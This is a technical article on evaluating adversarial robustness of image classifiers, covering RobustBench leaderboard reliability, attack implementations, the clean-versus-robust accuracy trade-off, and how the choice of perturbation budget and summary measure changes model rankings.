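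Because of this case, AutoAttack now raises a warning flag whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached, which on CIFAR-10 means more than 20 images. In April 2026, two entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard had the flag, and another 32, mostly older ones, had "Unknown" in the flag column.

The flag did not catch MeanSparse, an operator that developers add to a network after training. When one of the network's internal values is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average to remove the small changes that an attack causes. This also flattens the gradient at those values. Adding MeanSparse to the top CIFAR-10 network raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put the modified network first.

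An adapted attack then combined APGD with the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used against operations without a usable slope. It brought the modified network down to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second, behind the network it was meant to improve. The same happened on two other networks for which RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 board give all the figures:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
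|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All six MeanSparse entries across the leaderboards appeared to improve on the networks they modify, but their best known robust accuracy is now lower than that of those networks. This does not prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, because the CIFAR-10 leader's score comes from AutoAttack alone and a further attack might lower it too.

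The other flagged entry, a network with a component based on differential equations, had a similar history. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when evaluators ran APGD on the network it was built from and tested the resulting images on the modified network. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%.

### How close is AutoAttack to the true figure?

Sixteen of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score. For eleven of them, the difference is at most 0.13 points, and the developers had added the MultiTargeted attack to their own evaluation. For the other five, the difference is between 0.37 and 11.10 points: the k-Winners-Take-All network, the two MeanSparse networks, the network with differential equations, and MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of two networks.

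AutoAttack thus seems to be close to the best available attack on conventional adversarially trained networks, but less reliable on networks with unusual components. On the CIFAR-100 board, a newer attack, MALT, lowered two conventional networks' scores by only 0.01 and 0.06 points. But the evidence is incomplete, because many of the other 83 entries may not have faced a second attack. A proof of robustness would remove this uncertainty, but only one entry on the main board has one.

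Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested the attacks instead of the defences. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture. For each picture they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack had found, and they scored each attack by how close it came to that minimum:

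optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, and A* is the same area computed with the smallest known change for each picture. The budgets run from 0 to ε₀, at which the combined attacks fool the network on every picture. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result on every picture.

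Under the ℓ∞ norm, the targeted version of APGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. This supports its central place in AutoAttack. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports combining several. The scores average over many budgets, so 97.6% does not mean that the leaderboard's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 2.4 points too high. The scores are also relative to the other attacks, so a small harmful change that every attack misses does not lower any of them.

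Different implementations of the same attack varied far more. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, APGD scored 97.5% in its original code and 77.5% in ART, a widely used software library. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, the scores were 90.9% and 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the limit of 2,000 passes. Part of the gap therefore comes from the limit, and the gap might be smaller without it.

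On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored only 39.1%, compared with 97% for APGD in the AdvLib library. The original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that such small differences can greatly change how robust a model appears. RobustBench limits the problem by running the same code with the same settings on every entry. Robust accuracy computed with a different library may not be comparable with the leaderboard's figures, even if the named attack and budget are the same.

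### How much of a lead is chance?

Even with a perfect attack, the score would have sampling error, because another 10,000 pictures of the same kind would give a slightly different result. If a share p of n pictures is counted as correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the CIFAR-10 leader, this is √(0.7371 × 0.2629 / 10,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 72.8% to 74.6%. Randomness in the attacks matters much less. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points.

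The leader is 0.61 points ahead of the MeanSparse network in second place. The next gaps are 1.51 points between second and third, 0.52 between third and fourth, and 0.38 between fourth and fifth. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between the top two would be about 0.62 points, so a lead of 0.61 could easily be due to chance.

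But all the models are tested on the same pictures, and some pictures are hard for every model. A paired test therefore uses only the pictures on which one model succeeds and the other fails. If the first model alone succeeds on b pictures and the second alone on c, the first model's lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. The leader's advantage of 0.61 points is 61 pictures. If the two models differ on 401 pictures, split 231 to 170, the standard error is 0.20 points and the lead is three times as large, which is unlikely to be chance. If they differ on 1,601 pictures, split 831 to 770, the standard error is 0.40 points and the lead could easily be chance.

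The top two models probably differ on few images, since one is a modified copy of the other. The leaderboard gives only totals, so readers can't work out b and c from it. But both models are in the Model Zoo, RobustBench's public collection of trained models, so anyone with enough computing time could count b and c.

The ImageNet sample is half the size, at 5,000 images, and the standard error of the leader's score is about 0.69 points. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by 0.12 points, or six images. Even a paired test would find that lead significant at the 5% level only if the two models differed on no other images.

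## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

The leader on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 board has 93.68% clean accuracy, about one point below the board's vanilla model at 94.78%. This gap probably understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the leader is a much larger network trained on far more data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust models with the best vanilla CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.50%. The leader is 5.8 points below that classifier and makes 632 errors on the test set instead of 50.

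A fairer test is to train one architecture twice on the same images, once with a defence and once without. In such a test, the CIFAR-10 architecture of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, got 95.29% from ordinary training of a WideResNet-34-10, 85.49% from adversarial training, and 84.92% from their own method, TRADES. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured a drop from 93.81% to 83.51%. Without extra training data, the defences therefore lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 to 10 points. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

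### A task where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
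- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. A classifier built for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

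An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, so the weak features now point to the wrong label. The accuracy of a classifier that uses their average drops from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only that sign has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

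Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this task faces the same limit. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then:

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 1% clean error can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 4% clean error at most 76%. At 5% clean error the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature reaches.

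The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong and weak features disagree. Without an attack, they disagree on about 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. A classifier with 1% clean error can therefore follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of those inputs. Under attack, the strong feature is right and the weak ones are wrong on 95% of inputs. These look exactly like the unattacked inputs whose features disagree, so the classifier again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, which makes it right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, both kinds of feature are wrong, and a classifier could gain almost no robust accuracy there without losing much more clean accuracy.

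More training data can't remove this limit, because it holds even when the distributions are known exactly. Tsipras and colleagues saw a related pattern in real networks. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but began to lower it as the training set grew.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

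robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an allowed change could push across its decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 leader has a measured natural error of 6.32% and a measured boundary error of 19.97%.

Reducing either part of the equation raises robust accuracy if the other stays the same, so the equation itself doesn't imply a trade-off. A trade-off arises when moving the boundary away from some inputs puts others on the wrong side. In an example from the same paper, inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. If a classifier always gives the same label, both errors are 50%.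 However, the attacker in this example can move an input far enough to change its correct label, which RobustBench's small budgets are meant to prevent.

TRADES trains a network to reduce both parts, with an adjustable weight between them:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalises the network when its output on an altered picture differs from its output on the original. Raising the weight 1/λ moves the boundary away from the training pictures, at the expense of fitting their labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. Five of the results were:

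| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a larger sacrifice of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increased robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2. The trade-off depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by just 0.25 points over the whole range of weights, while robust accuracy rose by 4.6.

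### Do photographs force the trade-off?

Yang and colleagues argue that attacked pictures from different classes don't meet, because the originals are too far apart. Two attacked pictures can meet only if the originals are within 0.062 of each other, which is twice the attack budget. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training pictures with different labels was 0.212, and the smallest between a test picture and a differently labelled training picture was 0.220. The classes were also far enough apart in MNIST and, once the researchers set aside a few duplicate or very noisy pictures, in a set of house-number photographs and a subset of ImageNet.

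They then proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at a budget of r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other, so a change of size r leaves it at most r from its own class and at least r from the others. Its own class is still the nearest, apart from possible ties at exactly r.

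The task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition. Its weak features are normally distributed, so any combination of their values can occur with either label, and its strong feature is sometimes wrong. The bound also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between the two means of a weak feature. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

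That conclusion goes further than the proof. The classifier in the proof measures distance to every picture that could belong to a class, whereas a real one has only the training set. Classifying CIFAR-10 pictures by their nearest training pictures gives only about 35% clean accuracy, according to *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring distances between the pictures in a dataset can't rule out closer pairs outside it. An altered picture can also become ambiguous without coming near any other picture in the dataset, as happened with the roughly one in ten attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged no longer to fit their labels.

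The two theoretical results are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues established that some tasks force a trade-off, but did not show that classifying photographs is one of them. Yang and colleagues established that a perfect classifier exists for the pictures in these datasets, which leaves open whether anyone can find one by training. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that even where a perfect classifier exists, current networks may owe their accuracy to fragile features and would lose some of it when robust training removes those features.

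### What more data changes

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the difficulty of combining accuracy with robustness was mostly in generalising to new pictures. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on its training pictures, but only 83.51% and 43.51% on test pictures.

Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the accuracy of TRADES under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and its clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. Clean accuracy was still about nine points lower than with ordinary training.

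Extra data helps more. RobustBench lists two versions of a WideResNet-70-16 that one team trained in 2020:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10 and additional pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Both accuracies rose, by 5.8 and 8.7 points, so at least part of the clean accuracy lost with the smaller dataset was due to a shortage of data. The second term of TRADES doesn't need labels for the extra pictures, because it only compares two outputs of the network. But an ordinary network might also improve with more pictures, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if the ordinary and robust networks were trained on the same data.

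*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an ordinary learning method reaches 100% clean accuracy. It argues on theoretical grounds that a learner may still fail to find the robust classifier, because robust classification needs more data.

### The gap across RobustBench

Bunzel extended the comparison with vanilla models to 186 robust models on four RobustBench boards. For each one, he subtracted a vanilla model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. The result depends on which vanilla model he used, so he calculated it with several:

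- The best, the median, and the median of the ten best results on Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark scores. He calculated each of these for all entries and again for entries marked as using no extra data.
- The best result up to the year in which the robust model appeared.
- A vanilla network with the same architecture, or a related one where he found no published figure for the same one.

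The mean gaps, in percentage points below the vanilla model, were:

| Board | Robust models | Best vanilla accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 99.50% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 99.50% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 96.08% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
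| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 91.00% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

Comparing robust models with the best vanilla model of the same year changes the first set of gaps by at most 0.12 points, because the vanilla accuracy records are old. The best CIFAR-10 result was already 99.37% in 2019.

These averages include old and unusual models, such as the certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy, which has the largest gap on the main board (54.77 points). Among the ten most robust models on each board, the mean gap to the best vanilla model was 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 5.70 under ℓ2, but still 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

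Robustness explains only part of the gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best vanilla model. On every leaderboard, the best entry marked "no extra data" has the same accuracy as the best entry overall, which suggests that the filter doesn't exclude models with extra pretraining. The 91.0% ImageNet result, for example, comes from CoCa, which was pretrained on a vast collection of captioned images and then adapted to ImageNet. Much of the gap may come from pretraining that the robust models didn't have.

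Matching the architecture should give a better estimate, but 94 of the 184 matches are proxies. For the WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel uses the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34%. He seems to have used the same number in the CIFAR-100 comparison by mistake. There he puts a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%. His CIFAR-100 figure for the similar WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The mean CIFAR-100 gap of 17.47 points is therefore probably much too high. The exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten of them for CIFAR-100.

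Even when the robust and vanilla networks have the same architecture, the measured cost depends on how the vanilla network was trained. Bunzel reports 96.0% accuracy for a vanilla WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while the one RobustBench lists has 94.78%. A robust network of that architecture with 93.69% clean accuracy is 2.3 points below the first and 1.1 below the second. Extra training data can also hide some of the cost. About a quarter of the robust models on the main leaderboard used additional real images, and many others used synthetic ones.

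Some smaller errors don't affect the gaps much. Bunzel calls a MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10 because he ranks by AutoAttack accuracy instead of best known robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is within 0.1 points of the actual leader's. A few figure captions contradict the tables. One gives the highest clean accuracy on the main board as 64%, although the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

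The most useful part of the study for CIFAR-10 is the set of exact matches on the main board, whose mean gap of 7.92 points is close to the 8 to 10 points found by training one architecture with and without robust training. The individual gaps range from 2.18 to 15.76 points, so the mean is a poor estimate of how much clean accuracy a particular model loses.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

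Two entries on the main board have higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's vanilla model. Both combine a vanilla network with an adversarially trained one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities for each label:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · accurate network's probability + α · robust network's probability

The weight α is between 1/2 and 1. MixedNUTS exploits the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Vanilla networks under attack are often wrong with almost complete confidence, so MixedNUTS ignores the accurate network's confidence and gives the label it predicts a probability of 1.

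If the networks disagree, the answer is the robust network's top label when that network gives it a probability more than (1 − α)/α above that of the accurate network's label. With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose the accurate network chooses "dog", and the robust network gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.30. The mixed scores are 0.48 for "cat" and 0.44 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". If the robust network had given them 0.45 and 0.35, the mixed scores would be 0.36 and 0.48, and the answer would be "dog".

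MixedNUTS also widens the difference in the robust network's confidence. It rescales the network's raw scores, pushes low ones towards zero and raises the results to a power, which shrinks narrow leads and enlarges wide ones. A search over 512 combinations sets the three numbers that control this step, along with α, without retraining either network. On CIFAR-10, the target is for the robust network to determine the prediction on 98.5% of the attacked pictures it gets right, so the method gives up a little robust accuracy by design.

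The results for the two networks and their combination, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second, were:

| Dataset | Accurate network | Robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The combination reduces the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but does not remove it. The result is best on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gains 1.92 points and loses 1.36, and its clean accuracy is still 3.3 points below that of the more accurate of the two classifiers it combines.

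Adaptive smoothing, the earlier method of Bai and colleagues, adds a third network to detect signs of an attack and adjust α for each picture. It reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it gains 9.99 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.95 points of robust accuracy, both more than MixedNUTS with the same two base networks. The third network also needs training on attacks, and it may not recognise kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

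Both methods run at least two networks on every picture. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters, compared with 267.2 million for its robust half, and needs about 25% more computation per picture. It is also harder to test, because giving the accurate network's choice a probability of 1 removes its gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore had to build an adapted attack that uses a smooth substitute. When they let the attack bypass only part of this obstacle, the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy appeared to be 42.97% instead of 41.80%.

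Other researchers are still trying to get a better balance from a single network, though *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as hard to handle. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a network on a mixture of clean pictures and several perturbation sizes. Its WideResNet-28-10 reached 94.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.27% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Doubling the weight on clean pictures raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered accuracy under attack to 46.63%. The network is not on RobustBench, so its accuracy under attack may not be comparable with the leaderboard's, but its clean accuracy is close to that of the vanilla WideResNet-28-10 listed there. The best robust accuracy listed for that architecture is 67.73%, from a network with 92.16% clean accuracy that was trained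 with 20 million synthetic pictures.

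## Does a higher score at one perturbation size mean a more robust model?

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are two points on the same curve. For each perturbation budget ε, the curve shows the share of images a model classifies correctly under every change of size ε or smaller. Clean accuracy is its value at ε = 0, and the score on RobustBench's main leaderboard is its value at ε = 8/255. The true curve never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed comparing models by the whole curve instead of by single points.

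The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy means that the curves of ordinary and robust networks cross. The ordinary network starts higher but falls almost to zero by about 4/255. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that the trade-off may only mean that each network is the most robust at a different perturbation size.

The curves of two robust networks can cross as well. In this invented example, the budgets are in units of 1/255:

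| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 88% | 80% | 68% | 50% | 28% | 10% |
| Model B | 84% | 80% | 75% | 69% | 62% | 54% | 45% |

Model B leads by 12 points at 8/255, but model A leads by 5 at 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet. If we draw straight lines between the listed points, the curves cross at about 5.7/255. Model A classifies more pictures correctly without perturbation, but 58 of every 100 fail between 6/255 and 12/255. Model B makes more mistakes at small budgets but still classifies 45 of every 100 pictures correctly at 12/255.

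Based on RobustBench's figures, some models change order as the perturbation size grows. The eighth-ranked CIFAR-10 model has higher clean accuracy than the top-ranked model (95.23% versus 93.68%) but lower robust accuracy at 8/255 (68.06% versus 73.71%). Their order must therefore switch somewhere between 0 and 8/255, but the leaderboard doesn't show at what size.

### Published cases of crossing

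Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the curves of five CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how their developers had trained them. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results at three ℓ∞ budgets were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
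| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with wide margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. However, the networks were small, with two convolutional layers, and the one in the fourth row was trained for a budget of 2/255. The results at 8/255 are therefore weak evidence of how these methods would compare if all the networks had been built for that budget.

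Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. Testing at a few budgets therefore can't rule out that the classifiers rank differently at budgets in between.

A cleaner comparison comes from Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, who trained the same architecture by the same method and varied only the training budget. The accuracies of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD were:

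| Attack budget | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85% | 79.08% | 76.69% | 71.01% |
| 4/255 | 56.39% | 65.46% | 68.50% | 65.20% |
| 8/255 | 19.37% | 36.20% | 48.77% | 52.53% |
| 12/255 | 4.28% | 15.48% | 31.17% | 39.27% |

In the first three rows, the best network was trained for a larger budget than the attack uses. When Sridhar and colleagues tried every whole-number budget, training at 5/255 gave the best defence against an attack of 3/255, and training at 9/255 gave the best defence against an attack of 5/255. They recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training budget until the error under the expected attack starts to grow.

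Training on perturbations larger than 8/255 can raise a model's leaderboard score at 8/255. Increasing the training perturbation from 8/255 to 12/255 raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 3.8 points at 8/255 but lowered it by 5.7 points at 2/255. A larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, gained only 1.0 point and lost 8.0. The change probably lowers clean accuracy too. Sridhar and colleagues put the clean accuracy of all their networks at around 85%, but the ResNet-18 trained at 12/255 loses about six points for each additional 2/255 of attack, and extrapolating that trend back to zero perturbation gives a clean accuracy of about 77%.

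### Why 8/255?

If the order of models depends on the budget, a ranking at 8/255 needs a reason for using that budget. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the usual budgets. They examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, and five considered a wide range. Liang and colleagues also found no rigorous justification and suspect that the choices are purely empirical. They note that RobustBench's condition that the correct label must stay the same within the budget would support other values equally well.

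There are reasons for both a lower and an upper limit on perturbation size. A change of less than half a colour step disappears when the attacker saves the picture as an ordinary image file. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, therefore regard budgets below 0.5/255 as unrealistic. The distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10 would keep attacked pictures of different classes apart up to about 27/255. The upper limit is lower for human viewers, because some pictures stop looking like their label at 8/255. Between 0.5/255 and the size at which a picture stops looking like its label, which differs from picture to picture, the only reason to choose 8/255 in particular is that other researchers use it.

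A fixed budget can also distort training. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of networks trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures bent at about 0.1, the budget used in training. The networks may have overfitted to this budget, since a training method can score well by moving the decision boundary just beyond the tested distance. The bend resembles the sharp loss of accuracy just above 0.3 in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

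If the budget is so large that every model scores 0%, it can't rank them. Some researchers limit attacks by "perceptual distance", which compares a pretrained network's internal responses to the original and altered pictures, and one earlier study set this budget at 0.5. Liang and colleagues searched for the smallest successful change to each of 85 pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and every change they found was far below 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, their attack fooled an adversarially trained network on every validation picture, so the network's robust accuracy was 0%.

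### Reducing the curve to one number

Several measures avoid choosing a single budget by summarising the curve, but each brings in a different choice. Applied to the two invented models, they disagree about which one is more robust:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 8/255 | 50% | 62% | B |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 8/255 | 77.0% | 74.3% | A |
| The same, divided by clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.88 | B |
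| Average accuracy from 0 to 12/255 | 61.0% | 67.4% | B |
| Median smallest perturbation | 8.0/255 | 10.9/255 | B |
| Area where accuracy is at least 70% | 475 | 440 | A |

The average accuracy over a range of budgets is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. Here model A has the higher average over budgets up to 8/255, but model B has the higher average up to 12/255, so the ranking still depends on which budget is chosen as the upper limit. The average also gives every budget in the range equal weight. That makes sense if nobody knows how large a change attackers can make, but an attacker who can use 8/255 has no reason to use only 2/255.

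Cinà and colleagues raise another objection, which is that the area depends on clean accuracy and so can't fairly compare models that start from different heights. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, had already proposed a correction. If a(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε and the range runs from 0 to ε₁, their measure is:

R = (1 / (a(0) · ε₁)) · ∫ a(ε) dε, integrated from 0 to ε₁

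R measures how much of its initial accuracy a model keeps. It is 1 if accuracy never falls and close to 0 if accuracy collapses immediately. Kunhardt and colleagues needed such a measure to compare networks trained on different datasets. R has a serious flaw as a way to rank models, because a classifier that labels every image "cat" gets a perfect 1. Kunhardt and colleagues also warn that R is misleading when chance accuracy differs, as it does between a task with two classes and one with ten.

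McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, count only the part of the curve where the model is accurate enough to be useful. If a business loses money on a handwriting reader that makes more than 5% errors, it won't care whether accuracy under a stronger attack is 40% or 20%. Their measure is the area under the curve up to the budget at which accuracy first drops below a threshold τ. With τ at 70%, a CIFAR-10 network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained at larger budgets, because most of their gains came where accuracy was already below 70%. In the invented comparison, model A wins with τ at 70%, but model B wins by 756 to 616 with τ at 50%. When no application is specified, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default τ based on the number of classes, which is 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for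 1,000.

The median smallest perturbation is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, if pictures the model already gets wrong count as zero. Unlike the mean, it isn't affected by a few pictures that are very hard to attack. But it is a single point on the curve, found by fixing the accuracy instead of the budget, so it doesn't measure how the model does at other budgets. For any model with clean accuracy below 50%, such as RobustBench's certified network, the median is zero.

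Liang and colleagues prefer to report the smallest perturbation for each picture, because it doesn't need a preset budget and shows which pictures are easiest to attack. A single run also yields the entire curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, whereas an attack with a fixed budget has to run again for each point. But the figures depend on the attack. For 88 CIFAR-10 pictures, their own solver and FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack, agreed closely under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Under ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, FAB gave a median of 10.50 and their solver 7.29, about 30% lower.

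A more radical alternative is to measure the share of allowed changes that cause an error, for instance among changes drawn evenly from within the budget. This suits accidental noise, but it can almost entirely miss vulnerability to attacks, because random changes run mostly parallel to the decision boundary. Suppose that a flat boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, and that an attacker can reach it with a tenth of the budget. The picture is easy to attack, yet fewer than one random change in 10²⁰ will cross the boundary. The measure also depends on the distribution from which the changes are drawn, and choosing that distribution is no less arbitrary than choosing a budget.

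### Changes measured in another norm

A curve describes robustness in only one norm and guarantees little robustness in others. On CIFAR-10, a model that is fully robust at RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget is guaranteed to be robust only to ℓ2 changes up to a sixteenth of the benchmark's ℓ2 budget. Full robustness at that ℓ2 budget guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255.

Real networks often do better than these guarantees. Risse and colleagues compared three networks under both norms and found that the one trained against ℓ∞ changes had the best curve under both, ahead of a version trained against ℓ2 changes and one designed to resist changes under all norms. The other two networks' curves cross within each norm, so which is more robust depends on the budget. At 2/255 under ℓ∞ the ℓ2-trained network was more robust, and at 0.1 under ℓ2 it was less robust. Both are common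 budgets, so a reader who saw only these two results would wrongly conclude that the order depends on the norm.

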